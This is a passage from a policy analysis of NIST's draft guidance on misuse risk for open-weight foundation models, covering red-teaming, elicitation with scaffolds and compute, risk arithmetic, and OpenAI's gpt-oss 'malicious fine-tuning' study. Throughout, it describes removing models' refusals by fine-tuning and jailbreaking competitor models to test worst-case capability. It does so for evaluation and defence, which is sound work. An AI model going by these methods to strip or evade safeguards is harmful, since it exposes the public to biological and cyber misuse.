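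Practice 4.2 is red-teaming the safeguards. The institute recommends that developers consider every level of access an attacker might have, from an API to direct access to the code and parameters, and find the lowest level at which the red team succeeds. The result can help a company decide how to release its model. If the team fails through the API but succeeds with the weights, the company has a reason to keep the weights private. If it publishes them, everyone gets the highest level of access, and the API result no longer provides any reassurance.

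The institute also suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and as part of a larger system. For open weights, the test without safeguards matters most because users can remove them. If the red team has less time or skill than real attackers, the developer can compensate by giving the team extra access or splitting a hard task into parts.

The draft names fine-tuning and scaffolding as modifications to test, but it does not specify how much of either, or whether developers should also try merging models or giving them new reference material. A developer could run one short fine-tuning session and reasonably claim to have followed Practice 4.1, and two careful companies could test the same model and report very different results. NIST could publish a minimum list of modifications and revise it regularly, since new techniques appear every few months and a fixed list would soon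 be out of date.

The draft partly makes up for this by suggesting that developers record each evaluation in enough detail for someone to repeat it. If Larch published that record, a reader could at least see whether its evaluators had removed the refusals before testing.

### The margin of safety

Once Larch has test results, it puts safeguards in place (Practice 5.1), estimates the remaining risk (Practice 5.2) and decides how to release the model (Practice 5.3). For the release decision, the institute suggests leaving a margin of safety between the risk a developer has estimated and the risk it expects in the world. The margin allows for what people may learn after release about misusing the model, augmenting it or getting around its safeguards. It should be larger when the possible harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain.

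A closed model's provider can begin with a small margin and tighten access if someone discovers a new technique. Because Larch cannot tighten access to copies it has already released, its margin has to cover everything people might learn while those copies remain useful. This is a strong reason for open-weight developers to use a larger margin than closed-model developers, though NIST does not draw this distinction.

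Suppose Larch has decided not to publish a model that could break into more than 25 of the 50 computers, and its model's best test score was 22. Larch could publish if it added a margin of 2, for a total of 24, but not if it added a margin of 6, for a total of 28. The institute does not say how large the margin should be or how to calculate it.

A developer could use a proxy model to roughly estimate the margin. If evaluators got Cedar to break into 11 computers when it was new, and can now get it to break into 18 using a year's worth of better scaffolds and training data, the gain was 7. Adding 7 to Larch's score gives 29, which is over the limit. Cedar's first year may be a poor guide to Larch's, but it is better than a guess. The institute recommends studying proxy models and leaving a margin, but it does not suggest using proxy models to set the margin.

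It is also unclear whether the margin applies to the model's total risk or its marginal risk. A better scaffold would help people who use Cedar too. If it raised Larch's score from 22 to 29 and Cedar's from 18 to 24, the difference between them would grow only from 4 to 5. A developer that looks only at marginal risk might therefore conclude that it hardly needs a margin, even though both models would be much more dangerous.

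### Safeguards for published weights

An appendix to the second draft lists ways to reduce misuse. Many of them, such as filtering requests, banning users or going back to an earlier version, depend on the developer running the model. Others can still work to varying degrees after the developer publishes the weights.

Some safeguards are applied during training. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, try to make the model forget it afterwards, or train the model so that its safeguards are harder to remove by fine-tuning. One way to make them harder to remove is to simulate an attacker's fine-tuning and adjust the weights to slow its progress. These defenses are attractive for open models because they are built into the weights. The tampering tests that Casper and colleagues survey show that they are also limited. The institute advises developers to rely on a safeguard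 only when they have evidence that it works.

A developer can also offer the model through an API before publishing the weights. Larch could do this for three months, read the requests that its monitoring flags, and see whether anyone tries to use the model for ransom attacks. If the results were bad, it could still withhold the weights. The institute also suggests beginning with a limited audience, such as security professionals who can fix weaknesses before everyone has the model. An API trial is good advice because it is Larch's only chance to observe real users and still change its mind. However, API users have the version with its safeguards on, so three months without misuse would not show what people could do after fine-tuning the weights. The trial therefore cannot replace the tests in Practice 4.1.

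The appendix suggests that, after publication, developers keep a channel for reports of misuse and work with hosting platforms against copies that people distribute to increase misuse. If someone uploads a version of Larch's model with its refusals removed and advertises it to hackers, Larch can ask the hosting site to delete it. Fewer people will then come across it by accident, but determined criminals can get it elsewhere or make their own.

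The most durable measures work no matter which model an attacker uses or how they have altered it. The institute suggests helping security professionals repair vulnerable systems, and working with scientists to screen orders for synthetic DNA so that companies do not sell dangerous sequences to the wrong people. No developer can do all this alone, and Larch cannot count on small businesses to update their software before its release date.

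### Objectives that lose force after release

Objective 3 no longer applies once Larch publishes the weights, because anyone can then access them without permission. Of the remaining objectives, Objective 6 is weakened the most. Its practices include monitoring APIs and other distribution channels for misuse and responding to incidents, perhaps with stronger safeguards. Larch can monitor its own API and ask hosting sites to watch for misuse, but it cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines. When a developer cannot reduce access to a model, the institute recommends planning how incidents will inform the developer's future models, though this cannot stop harm from the model already published.

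Rewarding people who find flaws is still worthwhile, but Larch can fix those flaws only in new versions, and anyone can keep using the old one. A safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for honest safety work, also matters less for open models, because researchers who have the weights do not need an account.

Larch can continue the measurements under objective 4 after release, and probably should, since the model's possible uses keep changing. But the results can no longer affect whether Larch publishes the model. Nearly all the protection has to come from work the company does before release under objectives 1, 2, 4 and 5.

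Disclosure under objective 7 becomes more valuable when others can modify a model. NIST recommends telling downstream developers how to manage misuse, and advises people who adapt a model to start from the original developer's information and pay particular attention to objectives 5 and 6. This advice could help a university department that accidentally weakens a model's refusals while fine-tuning it to write Welsh, but someone who removes the refusals on purpose will ignore it. If Larch, the original developer, had published its tests, the department could repeat them on the new version.

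### How the second draft changed

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST listed its main changes in that notice. It had clarified the importance of marginal risk, added advice for other companies in the supply chain, and made the guidelines more useful to open-model developers and more proportionate for them. It did not attribute particular changes to particular comments. The two texts differ in several ways that affect open weights:

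| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | One recommendation compares the model with other resources attackers have | The whole document applies to marginal risk |
| Limit on risk | Set a threshold for each threat profile | Consider the organization's risk tolerances |
| Margin of safety | Between estimated risk and the organization's tolerance | Between estimated risk and expected real-world risk |
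| Capability tests | Assess what an attacker could do with the weights and other tools | Maximize performance through prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning or other means |
| If the risk is too high | Modify, delay or cancel the deployment | Modify or delay the deployment |
| Misuse of published weights | Consider other ways to detect patterns of misuse | Keep a channel for reports and work with hosting platforms |

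The emphasis on marginal risk helps open-model developers because it considers only the risk a model adds to what is already available. Under Practice 5.1, the institute's first draft warned that sharing weights can severely limit a developer's ability to monitor and respond to misuse. The second draft omits that warning from the practice, although its appendix still includes a similar one about recalling weights and preventing further modification. The first draft's appendix also had a separate heading on whether the level of access to weights was appropriate. The second draft instead has a heading on releasing a model in stages, which presents publication more as an eventual step that developers should approach carefully.

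The guidelines on capability testing now explicitly include fine-tuning as part of getting the best performance from a model, which is an improvement for open weights. But the institute dropped a sentence about assessing what attackers could do if they had the weights and could connect the model to other tools. The guidance on scaffolding includes much of the same content, but the dropped sentence described an open-weight attacker exactly and would have been harder for a hurried developer to overlook.

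The first draft also set a stricter standard of evidence. To justify a claim that an attacker was unlikely to be able to misuse a model, a developer was supposed to verify that a well-resourced red team could not do it. In the second draft, the institute recommends evaluating whether such a team can. The first draft also advised developers to define the period for which their red-teaming results would hold, and to allow for what the public might learn in that time. This advice was especially useful for weights that stay in circulation for years. The second draft still mentions information that may become public, but not the period.

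The new definition of the margin of safety is harder to apply. In the first draft, a developer with a limit of 25 might refuse to go above 20, leaving a margin of 5. In the second draft, the developer in effect assumes that the true figure is higher than the measured one. The two methods can give the same result, but only if the developer has set a limit, and the institute no longer recommends a threshold for each threat profile.

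### What commenters wanted

The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, responded to the first draft in September 2024 and later wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The second draft's treatment of marginal risk and open models makes this claim plausible. Open-model advocates have less reason to be satisfied with the monitoring sections, where much of the advice still suits companies that run their models themselves.

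Industry worried about whether the advice was practical. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, called the first draft an important first step and welcomed its account of how hard it is to predict and measure misuse. They asked the institute not to rush the work, to be clear about where the science of measurement is lacking, and to consider whether companies could feasibly comply. The second draft largely meets the last two requests. The institute acknowledges in it that some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully given the state of the science, and that practices may vary with a developer's size and resources. This flexibility is fair to small developers of open models, but it weakens the guidelines because a small team can publish a model as dangerous as a large company's.

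In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked the institute to separate predictable risks from those that depend on context, and to address misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents. It also asked for a way to report incidents after deployment. The second draft extends reporting channels to the public and adds appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, but its seven objectives do not address networks of agents. That omission matters for open-weight models because anyone can run many copies of a model and connect them.

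*Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, from the safety group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommended reorganizing the objectives to follow a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The AI Safety Institute kept its seven objectives but added a diagram showing which stages each one applies to. In *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, another safety group, praised the added detail on timelines and the advice for other companies in the supply chain.

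The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) pointed out that the second draft does not help developers prevent biased models or unlawful discrimination. The institute had deliberately limited the guidelines to misuse, so a developer who follows them closely could still publish a model that treats job applicants unfairly. NIST has not published a third draft that responds to comments on the second.

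### No rule for withholding the weights

None of the changes added a rule for when a developer should keep its weights private. If the risk is too high even with safeguards, the institute advises developers to decide whether to modify or delay the deployment. It also says that delaying a model's development may be appropriate. The first draft went further and mentioned canceling a deployment or not developing the model at all.

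Larch's limit of 25 was therefore its own choice. It could have chosen 35, or set no number and relied on a general sense of its risk tolerance. The institute also recommends revising plans when the expected benefits of a model increase. Suppose Larch's sales team finds a large hospital chain that wants the weights. Larch could decide that the benefits now justify a limit of 30, and publish a model it would have withheld a month earlier.

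There are reasons to leave this choice to developers. NIST is not a regulator, and the science in January 2025 was too immature to support a single number for every kind of misuse. Benefits also matter, and a hospital may gain a great deal from running a model on its own computers. But NIST could have recommended, without naming a number, that developers of open-weight models set their limit before testing and have someone outside the company approve any later increase. If Larch sets its limit too high, it can only be more careful with its next model, while the provider of a closed model can restrict access the next day.

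## NIST's advice on tools and on improvement after release

The U.S. AI Safety Institute says little about tools in the main text of its second draft. Practice 4.1 mentions software scaffolding as one way to get the best performance from a model, without describing how. Appendix D, on chemical and biological misuse, and Appendix E, on cyberattacks, give more detail. Most of their advice is about what organizations "can" or "may" do.

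### Tools in chemical and biological tests

In Appendix D, the institute suggests testing a model with the tools a human expert would normally use. A biologist looks up papers, runs software that analyzes DNA and protein sequences, and operates instruments. The institute's examples include:

- retrieval of relevant passages from a collection of documents
- domain software, such as bioinformatics programs and AI models that specialize in biology or chemistry
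- connections to laboratory equipment, and isolated test copies of commercial services such as DNA synthesis
- more computing at run time, so that the model can reason for longer or make more attempts.

In pilot studies that the institute ran with its British counterpart, models did better at DNA and protein sequence tasks when they could run Python code and bioinformatics packages.

The institute also recommends testing with images where they matter. Someone whose experiment has failed could photograph the result or the equipment and ask the model what went wrong, which a text-only test would miss. Voice could matter too, since people in a laboratory often have their hands full. The choice of scaffold can make a large difference in these tests. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran the same models in seven scaffolds, and Kimi, an open-weight model, scored from 28.1 to 72.7 on tasks that mix text with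 other media. An evaluator who picked the worst scaffold would have seriously underestimated the model.

As a shortcut, Appendix D lets developers with limited resources compare their model's score on a question-and-answer test with that of a widely used model whose risks are better understood. This works only if tools help both models about equally, which is not always true. *MuninAI* (2026) gave three open-weight models tools for searching research papers. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.5 for two Qwen models but by only 0.16 for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. Without the tools, the Qwen models scored about 0.34 and 0.38, and gpt-oss-20b scored about 0.41. With them, both Qwen models reached about 0.87 and gpt-oss-20b reached 0.56, so a developer who compared the models without tools would have learned almost nothing about how they ranked with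 them.

NIST also recommends giving human experts all the relevant software and web resources when measuring how well they do without a model. In an invented example, novices with a search engine and standard biology software answer 30 of 100 practice questions correctly. They answer 35 when they can also chat with a model, and 55 when the model can operate the software for them, so the connected model adds 25 correct answers. If the evaluators had withheld the software from the first group, that group might have scored 15, and the evaluators would have attributed 40 correct answers to the model. California's SB 53 later had to address the similar problem of harm that a model causes in combination with other software.

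### More computing at run time

A model can often perform better with the same weights if it uses more computing. In Appendix E, the institute lists longer reasoning, more tool calls, and repeated trials from which the evaluator takes the majority answer or the best one. Taking the best answer works when success is easy to check, for example when a program either runs or crashes.

If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 10% for one attempt, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so extra attempts raise the chance of success by less than this formula predicts.

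NIST notes that an attacker may be able to try many times against a local copy of a target but need high accuracy against a closely monitored remote one. It suggests that evaluators record or control their costs, partly to approximate what an attacker would be willing to spend. For an open-weight model, the budget should be generous, since users with their own hardware pay no fee per request.

NIST does not specify when evaluators should stop adding computing power. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that small computing budgets could substantially improve a model's results in cyber tests. It recommends that evaluators increase the budget until the score levels off, then show that it has. This is a better rule for open weights than a fixed budget, although a score that levels off with one scaffold can rise again with another.

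### The elicitation procedure

Appendix E contains the draft's most detailed advice on elicitation. The institute suggests that evaluators keep two sets of similar tasks, a development set for trying out prompts and scaffolds and a test set for the final measurement.

Larch, the invented company whose modified model broke into 22 of 50 practice computers, could have reached that number as follows:

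1. Larch sets up 30 other practice computers as a development set. The 50 remain untouched.
2. It tries the model in three scaffolds, which succeed on 9, 11 and 13 of the 30. It keeps the third.
3. Staff read the transcripts of failed runs, which record what the model wrote and what each tool returned. The model keeps trying to use a debugger that nobody installed.
4. Larch installs the debugger and lists all the available tools in the opening prompt. The score rises to 16.
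5. Larch stops making changes and runs the final version on the 50 test computers, where it succeeds on 22.

The success rate fell from 53% on the development set to 44% on the test set, partly because Larch had tuned the scaffold to suit the first 30 computers. Tuning it on the 50 test computers instead would have made the result too high. The new model would then have looked more dangerous than Cedar, the older open model in the example, unless Larch had tuned Cedar's scaffold in the same way, so overestimating the danger is not as safe a mistake as it may seem.

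Reading transcripts takes little effort and can keep evaluators from mistaking a missing program for a missing ability. But transcripts show only the tools a model tries to use, so the institute also suggests providing what a human expert would have, such as a code interpreter, a file editor or a web browser.

Many cyber tests use published puzzles, so a model with a browser may find the solutions online. The institute recommends private test data to reduce this risk. It also suggests publishing ablations, which are repeat tests with one component removed. Readers could then see how much of Larch's 22 came from the debugger and judge how much another tool might add.

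### How much scaffolds have raised scores

Two experiments from 2026 show how much a scaffold can matter when the weights stay the same. Neither tested dangerous tasks. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, on the 200 tasks of ProgramBench. Each task asks the model to write a whole program from scratch that behaves like an existing one. The model had up to 300 steps per task and no network access. Only the scaffold changed:

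| Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|
| Minimal, with a command line only | 45.14 |
| Minimal, plus tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | 48.68 |
| NanoHarness, the researchers' own modular scaffold | 51.35 |
| OpenCode | 52.48 |
| Claude Code | 52.76 |

The best scaffold added 7.6 points, and simple file tools alone provided almost half of that. Adding a component that shortens the record of earlier work lowered the score by 3.85 points, probably because the model lost details it needed later. An evaluator who assumes the most elaborate scaffold is the best could therefore underestimate a model, which is a good reason to compare several scaffolds on a development set.

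The gain also depended on the task. On 300 SWE-bench Pro tasks, which involve repairing faults in existing software, the same model scored 33.7 with the minimal scaffold and 34.3 with OpenCode. Hu and colleagues suggest that such repairs follow a fairly fixed routine and developers may have trained their models to do them.

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, automated a procedure much like the one in Appendix E. They used 120 travel-planning tasks, 48 for development and 72 for the final test. A separate model, Kimi K3, read the records of each round and proposed changes to the scaffold (the "harness" of the title), and the researchers' program kept changes that passed fixed rules. Scores are generally averages of four runs. On the test tasks, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-4B improved from 0.16 to 0.30, and the larger Qwen3.5-9B from 0.32 to 0.44.

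Much of the smaller model's improvement came from delivering a usable plan more often, in 90% of runs after the changes, up from 55% before. The researchers then fine-tuned it on its own successful runs, and its score in the improved scaffold rose further, to 0.38. This matters for open-weight models because anyone who has the weights can both improve the scaffold and fine-tune the model.

Not every model gains this much. Tian and colleagues found that the same procedure had no effect on some other models they tried. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which used 642 coding tasks and three scaffolds, the choice of scaffold barely affected the accuracy of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. A third open-weight model, Inkling, did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one scaffold than in the others. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports a difference of up to 15% for an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking,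 on an older coding test.

### Forecasting gains after release

A developer can measure the effect of today's tools, but people will keep using an open-weight model with tools that do not exist yet. In Appendix D, the institute advises developers to consider this when interpreting test results, and suggests forecasting how performance may rise as tools and scaffolds improve. In Appendix E, it similarly suggests that developers use evidence to estimate how much elicitation after release might add to a model's capabilities, and include those estimates when they assess what the model can do.

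The institute suggests a larger estimate when existing scaffolds may not suit the model, for instance because it differs fundamentally from earlier leading models. If a model that works by watching a screen and moving a mouse were tested in a scaffold built for typed commands, its first score would probably be far below what people could get from it a year later, once they had built a more suitable scaffold.

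Such a forecast would also give developers a firmer basis for choosing the margin of safety, which the main text leaves to them. In the comparison above, a developer that tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with only a command line should have expected others to gain several points quickly, because better scaffolds already existed. A developer that used NanoHarness would have been within 1.4 points of the best result. Good elicitation before release therefore reduces the part of the forecast that depends on existing tools, but not the part that depends on future inventions. The comparison can't measure the effect of future inventions, because all five scaffolds were available at the same time.

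Past models are an uncertain guide to how much a newer model will gain from tools. Hu and colleagues found that on ProgramBench, OpenCode consistently helped only the newest models, while older ones could not make good use of it. On software repair, some middling models gained more than the newest. A developer that bases its forecast on an older proxy model could therefore guess too high or too low, so it should give a range and explain the evidence behind it.

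After release, attackers and the wider security community will try a model on new tasks and build their own scaffolds for it. NIST concedes in Appendix E that evaluators "cannot realistically recreate this decentralized development process" in a time-limited test, and that the field still needs better ways to estimate the effect. It recommends watching how people adapt models already in use. This is useful, but it is more likely to find adaptations that people publish, and a criminal group that builds an effective scaffold has good reason to keep it secret.

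### From automated time to added risk

Appendix E also contains a short calculation that estimates how much risk a capability creates. The institute identifies three ways a model could increase cyberattacks. Automation lets each attacker attempt more attacks, attainment makes each attempt more likely to succeed, and accessibility lets more people attempt them.

In the worked example, an attack takes 10 hours, including 2 hours on a task that a model can automate. With the model, the attacker needs only 8 hours and can carry out five attacks in a 40-hour week instead of four. Automating 20% of the work therefore increases the number of attacks by 25%. In general, if a model automates a share *s* of the work, the number of possible attacks is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*), which here is 1/0.8 = 1.25. The institute then assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of attacks. If the original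 level of harm is 1, the new level is 1.25 and the model's misuse risk is 0.25.

The institute's example involves no rival model. The table uses invented figures to extend the example to a case where attackers already have an older open model that automates 15% of their time. Every amount is relative to the harm before either model existed.

| Situation | Older model automates | New model automates | Level with older model | Level with new model | Added by new model |
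|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No older model | – | 20% | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Older model available | 15% | 20% | 1.18 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| Later tools help only the new model | 15% | 30% | 1.18 | 1.43 | 0.25 |
| Later tools help both | 25% | 30% | 1.33 | 1.43 | 0.10 |

The new model's added risk falls from 0.25 to 0.07 when the baseline includes the older model, although the new model's abilities do not change. The institute's baseline is the current harm from a kind of cyber activity. If attackers already use the older model, current harm includes its effects, so a developer following Appendix E would get a figure near 0.07.

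Later tools can change that difference. If better scaffolds raise the new model's share to 30%, it adds 0.25, more than three times what the developer calculated at release. If the same scaffolds also raise the older model's share to 25%, the new model adds only 0.10, even though total harm is 43% above the original level. A developer who forecasts improvements should therefore forecast them for the older model too, and report total harm alongside the difference.

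Under the formula, the same gain in automation also raises the level more when automation is already high. Going from 20% to 30% automation raises the level by 0.18, from 1.25 to 1.43. Going from 60% to 70% raises it by 0.83, from 2.50 to 3.33. A tool that adds ten percentage points is therefore much more dangerous when the model already automates most of the work.

The institute warns against taking such numbers literally, because even automation is unlikely to have purely linear effects. The increase could be smaller than the formula predicts if each additional target is harder to break into than the last, or larger if easier attacks attract more attackers. The example also assumes perfect efficiency. If the attacker had to spend half an hour checking the model's work, the saving would be 1.5 hours instead of 2, and the increase would be about 18% instead of 25%.

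The calculation also leaves out attainment and accessibility. If a model raised attempts per attacker by 25%, the success rate by 10% and the number of attackers by 20%, and these effects were independent, the number of successful attacks would rise by 65% (1.25 × 1.10 × 1.20 = 1.65). Accessibility may matter most for open weights, because one skilled person can package a modified model with its tools and share it with people who could not have assembled them.

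The hardest step, which comes before any of this arithmetic, is estimating what share of a real gang's working time the model would save. Larch doesn't know this share, though it knows that its model broke into 22 of 50 practice computers. The institute suggests using data about past attacks and independent expert estimates, and acknowledges that there is no agreed method for modeling the risk. It asks developers to publish their assumptions where they safely can, so that security specialists can challenge them. Larch's most useful assumptions to publish would be the share of time it expects the model to save, the older models in its baseline, and the improvement it expects in each.

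## OpenAI's gpt-oss, tested after hostile fine-tuning

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models under a license that lets anyone change and redistribute them. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Fortune (2025) linked the release to the success of DeepSeek's open models, after which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness.

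Before the release, OpenAI removed the larger model's refusals, trained it further in dangerous fields, gave it tools and measured the result, much as the invented company Larch did with its own model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this experiment and calls it malicious fine-tuning. It is close to what Practice 4.1 of NIST's draft recommends. OpenAI had also argued for such tests in its comment to NTIA, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) repeats the argument that developers should test "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

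### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialist data and can spend a million dollars or more on computing. They assumed the attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Few criminal gangs fit this description, though a government might. OpenAI's researchers took the attacker's role, using the company's best training methods, which are probably better than those of most real attackers.

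OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). The researchers made one altered model for biology and another for cybersecurity. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without hurting its general performance, and then trained it further in each field. Both models could browse the web, and the cyber model also had a command line with common hacking tools. OpenAI blocked websites that contained answers to the tests and did not release either model.

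For comparison, the researchers used o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

### Results in biology

OpenAI used four main biology tests:

- **Tacit knowledge:** multiple-choice questions about practical know-how.
- **Long-form questions:** written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat.
- **ProtocolQA:** finding the mistake in a published laboratory procedure.
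- **TroubleshootingBench:** the same kind of task, with procedures that experts wrote from their own laboratory work and that are not online.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Paper Notes' summary of the OpenAI paper, lists the charted scores as percentages. The last row adds OpenAI's figures for human experts.

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
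|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b before tuning | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, with browser | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Refusals removed, with browser and biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
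| o3, refusals removed, with browser | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 80 | 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

A test of the published model can be misleading. On the long-form questions, gpt-oss scored zero before tuning because it refused to answer, and 62.5 after tuning removed its refusals, more than three times the expert figure. On tacit knowledge, removing refusals made no real difference, and nearly all the improvement came with the browser.

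The extra biology training, which required specialist data, added less than five points on each test. An attacker with much less money could therefore probably get most of the improvement, because removing refusals is cheap and OpenAI had already trained the published model to use a browser.

The two troubleshooting tests were the most reassuring, because gpt-oss remained well below the experts on both even after all the training. On tacit knowledge, the result depends on which expert score is used for comparison. The 80% in the table is the score for the experts' most common answer to each question. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and every model beat that.

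SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran further tests. Wallace and colleagues report that the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

The researchers also tested whether training on less biology data had made the model safer. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. With refusals removed, the two models did about equally well on biology. The result was disappointing because data filtering has protected some other models better.

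### Results in cybersecurity

The cyber tests included capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI reported that the altered model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges. The extra training had improved its score slightly, but by less than the margin of error. OpenAI also set up five simulated networks where an attack takes several linked steps, and no model completed any of them without hints.

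Wallace and colleagues explain that hostile fine-tuning helped so little here because the original model never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either, since the model did not try it in 74% of attempts and found something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging how long a tool would take or abandoning a promising approach too early. A better scaffold might correct some of these.

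Repeated attempts would also help an attacker. The researchers estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Making that many attempts is feasible against a private copy of a program, but hardly against a closely watched live system.

### The comparison with o3

OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss because it found that the altered model was not dangerous enough to reach the company's own threshold and did not add much to what existing open models could do.

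OpenAI calls the threshold "High". In biology, a model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could otherwise get, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. Since the altered gpt-oss was about as capable as o3 or less capable, it should be below High too. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed.

This argument is reasonable, and it has an advantage over a comparison with other companies' models because the threshold is fixed. But it does not show how far below the threshold gpt-oss is. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's methods, describes o3 as close to High and notes that it had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High. A model slightly weaker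 than o3 might therefore need only modest improvements to reach High.

These question-and-answer tests also do not directly measure how much a model helps novices, which is how the High threshold is defined.

The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence of marginal risk. The biology tests used a non-public version of o3 with its refusals removed, to represent what an attacker might achieve by jailbreaking it. For anyone who cannot reliably jailbreak o3, gpt-oss without refusals adds more than the scores suggest.

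### The comparison with open models

The comparison with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen is a better way to estimate what withholding gpt-oss would have achieved. Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI gave such comparisons more weight than in earlier releases because it could do little about misuse once the weights were public.

The fully altered gpt-oss scored 5.3 points below the best open competitor on the long-form questions, but 1.1 points above it on tacit knowledge, 4.4 above on ProtocolQA and 7.3 above on TroubleshootingBench. The TroubleshootingBench lead was statistically significant. That test covers practical knowledge that is hard to find online and that novices tend to lack.

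The researchers conclude that the release may add a small amount of new biological capability. This fits the scores better than OpenAI's statement in the model card that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

The true lead of gpt-oss over the other models may be smaller. OpenAI used jailbreak prompts to get around the other models' refusals but did not fine-tune them, and the table gives their scores without a browser. The researchers acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could do with those models. The error is fairly safe for a release decision because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, but the test does not show how dangerous the existing open models would be after similar treatment.

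The baseline changed even during the tests, because OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main open competitor and added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out. Against DeepSeek alone, the altered model's lead on tacit knowledge would have been 7.0 points instead of 1.1. NTIA's comparison with existing open models has the same weakness, since its baseline also changes as new models come out. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well.

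In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared the altered model only with o3, so the published results do not show whether gpt-oss has cyber skills that existing open models lack.

### The outside reviews

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and results from a trial run on o4-mini. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. OpenAI later said it had not asked outside assessors to repeat the fine-tuning because the work took so many resources.

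Their advice led to some improvements. METR reports that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, and that OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and reported more clearly which failures were refusals.

OpenAI declined to apply a more elaborate scaffold to every test because it expected little benefit. It also rejected a reviewer's suggestion to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria for High. The reviewer had argued that the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI replied that no other test gave the same information.

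METR's most important unresolved concern was that OpenAI had no clear criteria for High, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgment, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share these thresholds with METR or explain how it had set them. A holistic judgment is defensible, since no benchmark measures the danger directly. But unless OpenAI publishes the thresholds, outsiders cannot tell whether gpt-oss fell just short of High or whether the company will apply the same standard to its next open model.

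The review had other limits. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. Under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI had to approve METR's text before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to how the draft and final papers differed on the criteria for High. METR says its conclusions did not change.

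### Fields, effort and tools left out

OpenAI did not try to improve the model's ability to speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues say that gpt-oss was far from High in this area and that a little extra training was unlikely to change that. This was plausible in August 2025, when the model's scores on research and software tasks were no better than those of OpenAI's existing closed models. Chemistry is a less noticeable gap, because OpenAI's category covers biological and chemical threats together but the published tests are about biology.

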